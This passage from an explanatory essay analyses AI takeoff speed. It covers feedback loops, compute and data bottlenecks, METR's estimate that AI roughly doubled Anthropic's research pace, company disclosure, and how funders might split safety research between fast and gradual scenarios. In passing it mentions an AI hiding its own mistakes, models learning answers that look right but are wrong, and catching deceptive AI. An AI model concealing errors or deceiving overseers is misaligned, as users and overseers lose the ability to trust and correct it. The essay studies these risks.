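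Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.6% and the pace of hardware progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises the pace of hardware progress by 0.6% and the pace of software progress by 0.5%. If only one of them improves by 1%, its pace of progress rises by 0.6%, so its growth rate falls. If both improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates increase.

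Better AI can also help to pay for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to add these economic loops to the core loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms. The core loop is currently estimated at 0.56, so the loops through chips and data would have to supply the other 0.44 for progress to accelerate by itself. AI companies already spend much of what they earn or raise on more computing power.

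But these loops are slow, because they depend on new chip factories and power stations. If one company buys chips that another would have used, it can speed up its own research without speeding up the field as a whole. More hardware could therefore restart an acceleration that had stalled for lack of computing power, but this would probably take years.

### Waiting for the next generation

Even a company with all the chips it needs has to build each new system before that system can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that most models of self-improvement overlook this delay because they treat progress as continuous. As a result, they tend to imply that any growth faster than exponential will reach infinity by some date, shown on a graph as a vertical asymptote.

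Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity by any finite date. Suppose a company takes three months to build each generation of AI, and the gains themselves keep doubling, so that successive systems are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as good as their predecessors. After a year, the latest system is 1,024 times as good as the original. The growth rate rises every quarter, but capability stays finite because the company completes only four generations a year and each improves on the last by a finite amount.

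To improve without limit in a finite time, AI would have to fit infinitely many generations into that time. Ord proves that this requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up without limit. The times add up to a finite total if, for example, each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Christiano's series of ever-shorter doublings.

If the times shrink more slowly, with each generation taking three months divided by its number, they are 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 months and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

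Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Improvement loops in AI development vary widely in length. It can take decades to develop a new way of making chips, months to improve the main training run, and seconds to rewrite the software that a model uses to organise its work. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly while the rest stays the same.

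He suggests that an explosion might begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth would then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential when that time can't fall any further, and level off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

A takeoff could be hard to prepare for even without an asymptote. In the example where generation times shrink slowly, the company still gets through 30 generations in the first year, and the thirtieth takes three days. Ord warns that AI could make research dangerously fast just by multiplying its speed by ten, which would fit a decade of progress into each year without further acceleration.

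Training runs are the clearest case of a long generation time. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest now take three months or more. If they stayed that long, a six-month takeoff would have room for only about two new systems trained from scratch. That makes a takeoff within a few weeks hard to believe if it depends on such runs, but it doesn't rule out one within a year. If automated research went ten times as fast as today, each new run could use improvements that would take two and a half years at today's pace.

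Long training runs would therefore make a takeoff more uneven as well as slower. The funder's second applicant would have three months to study each system's failures, but the next system might be different enough that the lessons no longer applied.

Companies can also avoid the wait by improving an existing model with further training, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the main run. But a company that uses a threefold gain in training efficiency to cut a run from three months to one gets the same ability sooner, rather than a more capable system. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

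### Research that has to happen in order

Time also limits what a large workforce can achieve between training runs. If a problem has ten steps that each take a day, and each step depends on the result of the one before, a million researchers need ten days, the same as one researcher. The growth equation does not include this kind of limit.

Phil Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) adds a limit on how much research can be done in parallel. According to Epoch AI's post on his work, *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, this limit also affects whether self-improvement leads to an explosion, so comparing past growth in software quality with past growth in research effort is no longer enough to settle the question.

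A simple illustration, separate from Trammell's own model, shows how easily researchers could miss such a limit. Let E be research effort, with today's level equal to 1, and suppose the pace of progress relative to today's is

20 × E ÷ (E + 19)

Doubling today's effort makes progress 1.9 times as fast, which in noisy data would look almost the same as twice as fast. A hundred times the effort makes it 17 times as fast, a thousand times makes it just under 20 times as fast, and no amount of effort can make it more than 20 times as fast. This formula could fit past data on research about as well as one with no limit, because nobody has observed a thousandfold increase in effort.

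AI could raise the limit on research speed by working faster as well as in greater numbers. A system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person can finish a chain of reasoning in a fiftieth of the time, but it can't cut the wait for an experiment on fixed hardware by the same factor. We therefore can't infer much about the top speed of a company's research from how many researchers it could run in parallel unless we also estimate how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

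### Running out of data

AI developers have relied heavily on text from the internet to train their models. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed.

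AI research suits this method because a system can test a change and quickly see whether a model trains faster. Biology suits it less, since many answers require slow and expensive experiments. A shortage of data might therefore limit what the resulting systems are good at without stopping the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that the economy needs, and show that the former could accelerate without the latter. A company could then have AI systems that were superhuman at AI research but gave no better advice on medicine or politics than before.

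### What each bottleneck would do to a takeoff

Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck most likely to prevent a fast takeoff driven by software. If useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, and the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is near 0, millions of automated researchers would add almost nothing. If the elasticity is only a little below 1, the shortage of computing power would end the takeoff early, possibly after several years' worth of progress in less than one year.

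Human work would prevent a fast takeoff if automation stalled while people still had to do a large part of the research. If half the tasks were left to automate, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, research capacity could rise at most fourfold. By the earlier calculation, that would give about 15 months of progress in eight months. If a tenth were left, capacity could rise up to 100-fold, giving about four years of progress in eleven months. Slow growth in efficiency would be as serious an obstacle as a large human share of the work, and based on Tadepalli's figures, it is the more likely problem.

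Long training runs would delay a takeoff by months and make progress come in larger steps. Some research has to be done one step after another, which would cap the takeoff's speed, but this would prevent a fast takeoff only if the cap were just a few times today's pace. A lack of data would mostly limit the takeoff to fewer areas, although it could stop progress toward AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

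These bottlenecks could also occur together, and the tightest would limit the pace of progress. If that were computing power, AI could still speed up its own progress by helping to design chips and earning money to buy them. But the pace would then depend on how quickly people and machines could build factories and power stations, which would make a gradual takeoff much more likely.

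## Whether progress is already accelerating, and whether outsiders would see it

AI companies already use AI in their research, but the present pace of progress may be little help in predicting how fast takeoff will be, because the main views predict similar things for this stage. Christiano, like Chan and colleagues, expects AI to speed up research well before it can do all of it, and Yudkowsky predicts little about the years before the end. Even Naam, who doubts that the feedback loop can sustain itself, expects AI to make researchers more productive.

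A single increase in pace is therefore compatible with all of them. Takeoff will probably be gradual if progress runs at twice its old pace for the next five years, but fast if the pace doubles and then doubles again within months. It is therefore more useful to know whether the pace is still increasing, though this is harder to detect than a single increase.

### Test scores of released models

Cunningham and colleagues assume that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is roughly the same proportional improvement in AI. If so, a steady rise in points means steady exponential progress, and acceleration would make a graph of ECI scores over time curve upward.

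In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose by 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year. The public record therefore shows that progress sped up in 2024, but it shows no clear acceleration since.

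A change of method could produce a step like this even if AI did little of the research. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster progress to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of companies' spending on computing power. While that share was small, companies could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power.

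METR's time horizons give a similar but noisier picture. METR estimates the 50% horizon, the measure that Tadepalli used, by fitting a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. It also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends for deciding how much work to hand over without review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about three hours.

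METR used to estimate that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. Two months later, METR corrected its method and lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Other estimates of the doubling time since then, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, are close to four months, or eightfold growth a year. Horizons have clearly grown faster since 2024, but the size of the change depends heavily on the start date and the method.

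METR considers horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and the best models now complete most of the longest ones. In January, METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31. For horizons longer than these tasks, the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve, and one or two extra successes can move it by many hours. If horizons jumped from 20 hours to 100 within a few months, METR could not reliably distinguish the jump from a modest rise using these tasks.

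*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November evaluations of public models and concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Why automation can rise faster than progress

Anthropic measures automation more directly, by rating the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Yet in September, Anthropic found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

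The 26% covers work that Claude did under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam points out that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the research tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed none autonomously. Some of the increase could therefore come from tasks Claude already collaborated on, where moving to a leading role might save little time.

Even a real increase of this size might not speed up the overall work much. Suppose Claude does 26% of the work instantly and the rest takes people as long as before. The staff then finish in 74% of the time, so they work 1.35 times as fast. If they also have to check Claude's part, and checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work used to, they work 1.24 times as fast.

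A gain in researchers' productivity also produces a smaller gain in AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives one reason: progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, and faster research improves only the algorithms. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, which corresponds to algorithms contributing between half and two thirds of progress before the speed-up.

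Second, experiments also need computing power. If computing power matters as much as researchers' time and grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the labour speed-up. The following figures extend Cotra's assumptions to other speeds, with 1 as the old pace.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithmic progress needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
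| 1.1 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

A labour speed-up of 1.35 therefore makes progress about 10% faster, which would be almost impossible to detect in the scores of a few models. The gain could be smaller still if Claude does work that nobody would otherwise have paid staff to do, such as extra analyses of old experiments, because this raises Claude's share of the work without saving anyone time.

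The same arithmetic makes the share of automated work a misleading warning sign, because most of the acceleration comes when that share is already close to 100%. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. At exactly half, with no time spent on supervision, progress would be only 20% to 30% faster. At 90% it would be slightly more than twice as fast, and at 99% it would be 5.5 to 7 times as fast.

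### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that progress is accelerating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

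The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty because METR also had to choose how to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

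METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the apparent speed-up is measurement error.

These results are more consistent with Epoch's steady line than they seem. Epoch tracks the best public score from any company, so a company that starts behind can double its own pace without making that line rise faster. METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)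 He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including newer models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published for its Haiku 5.5 model.

METR's rough guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that these could not account for how long it has lasted.

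If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Anthropic's September finding and METR's November estimate can therefore both be right, since the overall pace could nearly double without AI causing a full doubling. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the estimate for all developers, the same share would mean that AI alone raised it to about 1.3.

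Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Her estimate is above the range in the table because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep increasing just to maintain a doubled pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which Cotra says fits her estimate surprisingly well.

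The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to labour speed-ups of 2 to 25 times, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as a company's. Still, if the true speed-up is near tenfold, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that each ECI point raises research productivity by 9% may be too low, and today's feedback loop may be closer to the 15% threshold at which they estimate it would sustain itself.

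Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several other reasons for doubt that METR listed. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on the rest of a researcher's job. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like acceleration. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this finding. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

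### How *AI 2027* and other forecasts compare

*AI 2027* gives dates and speeds that readers can compare with events, but they get opposite results depending on what they measure. Mowshowitz concludes from METR's assessment that AI research is accelerating several months ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, algorithms are improving about four times as fast as before by March 2027. If METR's central estimate is right, Cotra's conversion gives 2.5 to 3 times for Anthropic in October 2026, which is at least close to that pace. If the overall speed-up is only 1.3, the conversion gives about 1.5, and actual progress is probably behind the scenario.

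Naam grades the scenario by AI's time horizon, the length of task it can do with 80% reliability. The scenario forecast about 11 hours for July 2026. Using Epoch's rule of thumb that five ECI points double the time horizon, he estimates about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. By that measure, the scenario was only a little early. But the figure in OpenAI's internal records is about 15 minutes, 44 times shorter than the forecast.

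Naam reasonably takes this as a warning against relying on benchmarks. Real research includes vague instructions, unfamiliar code and decisions with no clear right answer. The records also show little improvement in the first seven months of 2026, which is evidence against rapid acceleration at OpenAI. However, the company's researchers may have given newer models harder tasks of the same length, in which case a level success rate could hide a large improvement.

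Forecasters who knew the field well did not expect METR's result. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Their surprise suggests that people who follow AI closely from outside the companies can misjudge even its present pace, and that its pace after full automation would be harder to judge.

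The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported much longer timelines in June 2026. Among answers that assumed AGI would arrive before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median strong forecaster in 2047. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could automate its AI research long before its AI meets that definition, so these dates are compatible with an acceleration beginning now.

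*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about what researchers think of the loop itself. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people, including eleven current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. They asked whether AI would automate AI research, what might stand in the way, how companies would use such systems and what governments should do.

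Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from running experiments, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

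Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvements, whereas academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. Company researchers have seen more of the progress firsthand. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have reasons to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure. One interviewee said that raising the subject could make someone look like a crackpot. The split is therefore poor evidence about which group is right.

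Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found ten of the 25 they interviewed through personal contacts and recommendations, so the proportions may not represent the wider field. The interviews are more useful for what participants said would change their minds. One suggested watching for a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, the gain Cotra now estimates for Anthropic. Another wanted to know when AI would manage 40-hour tasks, a length METR's current tests can't measure reliably.

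### How much warning outsiders would get

A company can use a new model for research months before selling it, so research could start accelerating before outsiders see the effect in any product. Seventeen of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their best coding and research systems for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected them not to and a fifth expected a public release.

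Their main reasons were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers uses up chips. One participant thought that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Other participants expected companies to keep selling their best models because they need revenue to raise money, and a company that holds a model back might lose customers to a rival. A company can also sell a smaller version and keep the full model for its own staff.

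A delay between building a model and releasing it matters more as progress speeds up, just as a fixed lag matters more for a rival company. If progress is ten times faster than before, holding back a model for three months leaves the public behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. A safety researcher who studies only released models could then be working on systems that no longer resemble the ones doing AI research.

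Outsiders can't independently check most of the signals that bear directly on acceleration:

| Signal | Who can see or check it | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of released models | Public | Faster progress since 2024, at a fairly steady pace |
| Revenue of AI companies | Partly public | Faster growth overall |
| Share of research that Claude leads | Self-reported by Anthropic | From under 1% to 26% in six months |
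| Employees' productivity | Self-reported by employees | About twelvefold |
| Test scores of unreleased models | Private, but METR had access | Progress about 1.9 times as fast |

Revenue is hard to fake for long, but it is a poor measure of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd explains that Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases.

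For example, if one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

Self-reported figures have a different problem, because companies can gain from making the number either larger or smaller. Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI doubles its pace of progress, which gives it a reason to report a number below two. In August, it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely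 too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the report. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the decision was. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

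Investors may welcome a high estimate, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that METR's assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic began selling shares to the public. Salvaggio also describes METR as having close ties to the industry. METR says it received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no other payment from the company. None of this shows whether the estimate is accurate, and outsiders can't check it themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

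Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. Any system of disclosure, including mandatory reporting, faces this problem, since the most convincing evidence of acceleration may also help others achieve it. Companies could still publish the size of the speed-up without explaining its causes.

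Sarma and colleagues call how much AI accelerates AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They think tracking it inside the laboratories would be far more reliable than trying to infer it from outside. METR's assessment supports this view. Outsiders got a warning only because one company let reviewers in, and there is no comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google available to them.

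The evidence now makes it hard to argue that AI has no substantial effect on the pace of AI research, at least at Anthropic, but it does not yet distinguish a fast takeoff from a gradual one. METR compared the average pace before and after October 2025, and its result is consistent with either a one-time increase or the start of a continuing acceleration. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but people disagree about whether it does.

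More data would help, though perhaps not soon enough. Suppose Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace in October 2026. By April 2027, it would make one year's worth of progress at the old pace if its speed stayed constant, and 1.4 years' worth if its speed doubled every six months. METR's confidence interval for the present speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8. A constant pace within that range would produce between 0.75 and 1.4 years' worth over the same six months, so the two cases would still be hard to tell apart.

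The difference would be plain by October 2027, when the company would have made two years' worth of progress in the steady case and 4.3 years' worth in the compounding case. But in the compounding case, it would already be progressing at eight times its old pace, and people who had to wait for its released models would find out even later.

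## Whether to spread research across scenarios or concentrate it

The evidence leaves both a fast and a gradual takeoff open, so the research a funder chooses might suit the one that doesn't happen. The choice depends on how likely each takeoff is, what each would need from researchers, and how much of that work others will do anyway.

In a fast takeoff, the danger may never look much more obvious than it does now. Companies and governments that aren't worried today would have little time to become worried, so the people who are already concerned would have to do most of the technical research on keeping very advanced AI safe.

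In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI systems would cause many of the same problems before more powerful ones did. A company that sells an AI accountant will lose customers if the system hides its own mistakes, so the company has a reason to fix this long before any AI could threaten humanity. Industry would then do much of the research, with far more money and staff than safety researchers have today. Today's safety researchers would help most by predicting which problems industry will neglect and starting on them early.

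Debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer to help a person judge it, illustrates the difference. Using AI systems to check one another is an obvious idea, so companies will probably try simple versions of debate on their own. In a gradual takeoff, a safety researcher can leave those versions to the companies and study where debate stops working, but in a fast takeoff she may have to develop them as well.

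Industry's help could be worth less than this suggests, because companies mostly fix the problems that customers notice, and a fix can hide a problem instead of removing it. For example, an AI trained on people's ratings learns to give answers that people rate highly, including wrong answers that look right. After years of such fixes, the remaining problems could be the hardest to see.

Some research may also take a long time no matter how many people work on it. If takeoff lasts ten years and the research takes eleven, starting when industry becomes interested is too late. Toby Ord agrees that this is a reason to do some of the work early, but he is unsure how early, since examples from business suggest a couple of years at most. Persuading every developer to adopt the results could take longer, just as geologists needed decades to accept plate tectonics.

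### Research for one speed and research for both

Each of the funder's two applicants proposes work that would be most useful under one speed of takeoff, but the value of many other projects depends more on the timeline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) favours detailed plans using existing techniques if AI research will be automated soon, and student outreach or a stronger safety community in China if it will take longer. For example, a student who needs six years of training could help with a fast takeoff in 2040 but would be too late for a gradual one that ends in 2030.

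Making safe AI cheaper to build should help at either speed. Suppose a safe system costs 1% more than an unsafe one. In a fast takeoff, a careful company can pay that and still finish ahead of a careless rival. In a gradual takeoff, dozens of companies have to accept the extra cost, and many of them might. If safety instead requires a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing, the careful company probably loses the race in a fast takeoff, and most companies in a gradual one refuse.

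Work aimed at one scenario can also be useful in another. Forethought points out that research for short timelines builds a community of researchers who can work on other problems if AI takes longer. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) claims that such research generally transfers well to longer timelines, and that work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. This is one person's judgement, but it seems plausible for technical research, since a method for catching a deceptive AI that works with three weeks' notice should also work with three years'.

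Ord suspects that people concerned about AI risk are neglecting projects that take five years or more to pay off. A book, for example, takes roughly five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so writing a book still has about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. People often have one option that is several times better than the next, and a 20% loss wouldn't change which option is best.

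### How much of the work industry has taken on

As of 2026, industry's behaviour partly fits the gradual picture. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It reasons that if AGI arrived in one jump, developers could practise only by treating present systems with more caution than their abilities warrant, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2, an early language model. With a series, they can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

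Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in this statement. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the statement inclines OpenAI to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company that learns by selling products also earns money from them, so its support for this approach is weak evidence that the approach makes AI safer.

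The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of people dedicated to safety research. Major AI conferences now accept over a hundred times as many safety papers a year as in 2019, and safety's share of accepted papers has risen more than 25-fold. Roughly 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

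Industry probably already does most alignment research if that includes getting chatbots to follow instructions, but its share may be much smaller if only methods that will work on systems far beyond human ability count. Nobody knows yet which methods those are.

Even inside OpenAI, there is doubt that technical work will be enough. In an essay that OpenAI published in September 2026, the writer calls for "extreme caution" and worries that no one is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising this quickly. The company plans to continue its technical research and to hold back further scaling when necessary, but the writer believes the situation requires broader interventions. Industry has met some of the problems early, as the gradual picture predicts, but it has not shown that it will solve them in time.

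### The case for concentrating on a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to attract perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before, because concern about AI could become as widespread as concern about climate change. They therefore think safety research today should generally prepare for a fast takeoff, where each extra researcher would make more difference.

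The expected value of one more unit of research on a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by the unit's leverage, which is how much it would improve the outcome if that scenario occurred. If a fast takeoff has a 10% chance and a gradual one 90%, the next unit should go to the fast case only if it has more than nine times as much leverage there.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to put numbers on a similar choice, between preparing for AI within 20 years and preparing for AI 20 to 70 years away. His model multiplies three ratios:

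value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on later AI = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total work on later AI ÷ total work on early AI)

Relevance allows for the fact that people can better predict what will be useful for AI that arrives soon. Total work includes everything anyone will do before the AI arrives. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians give

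0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so although early AI was less likely, extra work on it was about three times as valuable. However, the individual estimates differed enormously. Combining the lowest answers to all three questions gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

Cotton-Barratt also tried assuming that work attracts more work, so that a field 1% larger today will always be 1% larger than it would have been. The comparison then depends on past work instead of the eventual total. The median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much past work as early AI. That gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The figures are for arrival dates and are over a decade old, but the same reversal could happen with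 takeoff speed. A project that mainly recruits future researchers may do more good in a gradual takeoff, even if direct technical work does more in a fast one.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord make an exception for decisions that could change the speed of takeoff. Suppose a good outcome has a 40% chance in a fast takeoff and a 70% chance in a gradual one. A policy that cuts the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 15% raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 1.5 percentage points. A funder who assumes a fast takeoff would value the policy at zero, because that assumption implies the policy fails to prevent one.

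Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modelled closely on the brain. Safety researchers had opposed it because it would be hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But a system that nobody understands might be worse at redesigning itself, which could make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore suggest that this approach might be preferable overall. They also warn that publicising the power of self-improvement could encourage people to build self-improving systems.

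The same exception applies to research on slowing AI development. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as AI approaches recursive self-improvement. Research that informs that decision might prevent a fast takeoff, so a funder shouldn't assume that one will happen when judging the research.

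### The case for going where success is likeliest

Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is almost hopeless may prefer to work on a gradual one, even if few people are preparing for the fast case. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", after the card player who can win only if certain cards turn up and so plays as though they will. He applies the idea to timelines, arguing that if disaster is very likely overall, humanity may survive mostly in worlds where AI arrives late, and extra work could do more good there.

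Delaney also gives the opposite argument for people who think disaster is unlikely. For them, much of the danger comes from unusually short timelines, so they should work on those scenarios. Two people who agree that speed is dangerous could therefore choose opposite projects because one is more pessimistic about everything else.

The argument for avoiding scenarios where success is unlikely depends on why it is unlikely. It is weaker if the reason is that few people have worked on the problem, since that is a reason to help, than if the problem is very hard, which is a reason to work elsewhere. The table illustrates this with a simple rule, in which the chance of success is the total work done divided by the sum of that work and the amount needed for a 50% chance.

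| Scenario | Others' work | Work needed for an even chance | Chance of success | Chance with 10 more units | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 100 | 100 | 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| Fast takeoff, equally hard | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 7.6 |
| Fast takeoff, ten times as hard | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |

If both problems are equally hard, ten more units of research do three times as much good in a fast takeoff, even though success in that case is much less likely. If the fast takeoff is ten times as hard, they do more good in a gradual one. A funder would still have to multiply each gain by the probability of that kind of takeoff.

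A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's note argues that this consideration should change the allocation only modestly, because no argument about the difficulty of the problem seems very robust. Dismissing a fast takeoff as hopeless requires surprising confidence about how hard the problem would be in that scenario.

### Whether later and slower takeoffs offer more leverage

Forethought disputes the common view that short timelines clearly offer the most leverage. It compares worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and expects the later ones to have slower takeoffs. One reason is that companies will probably automate software research before the slower work of making chips. Another is that if improvements to AI are hard to find, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

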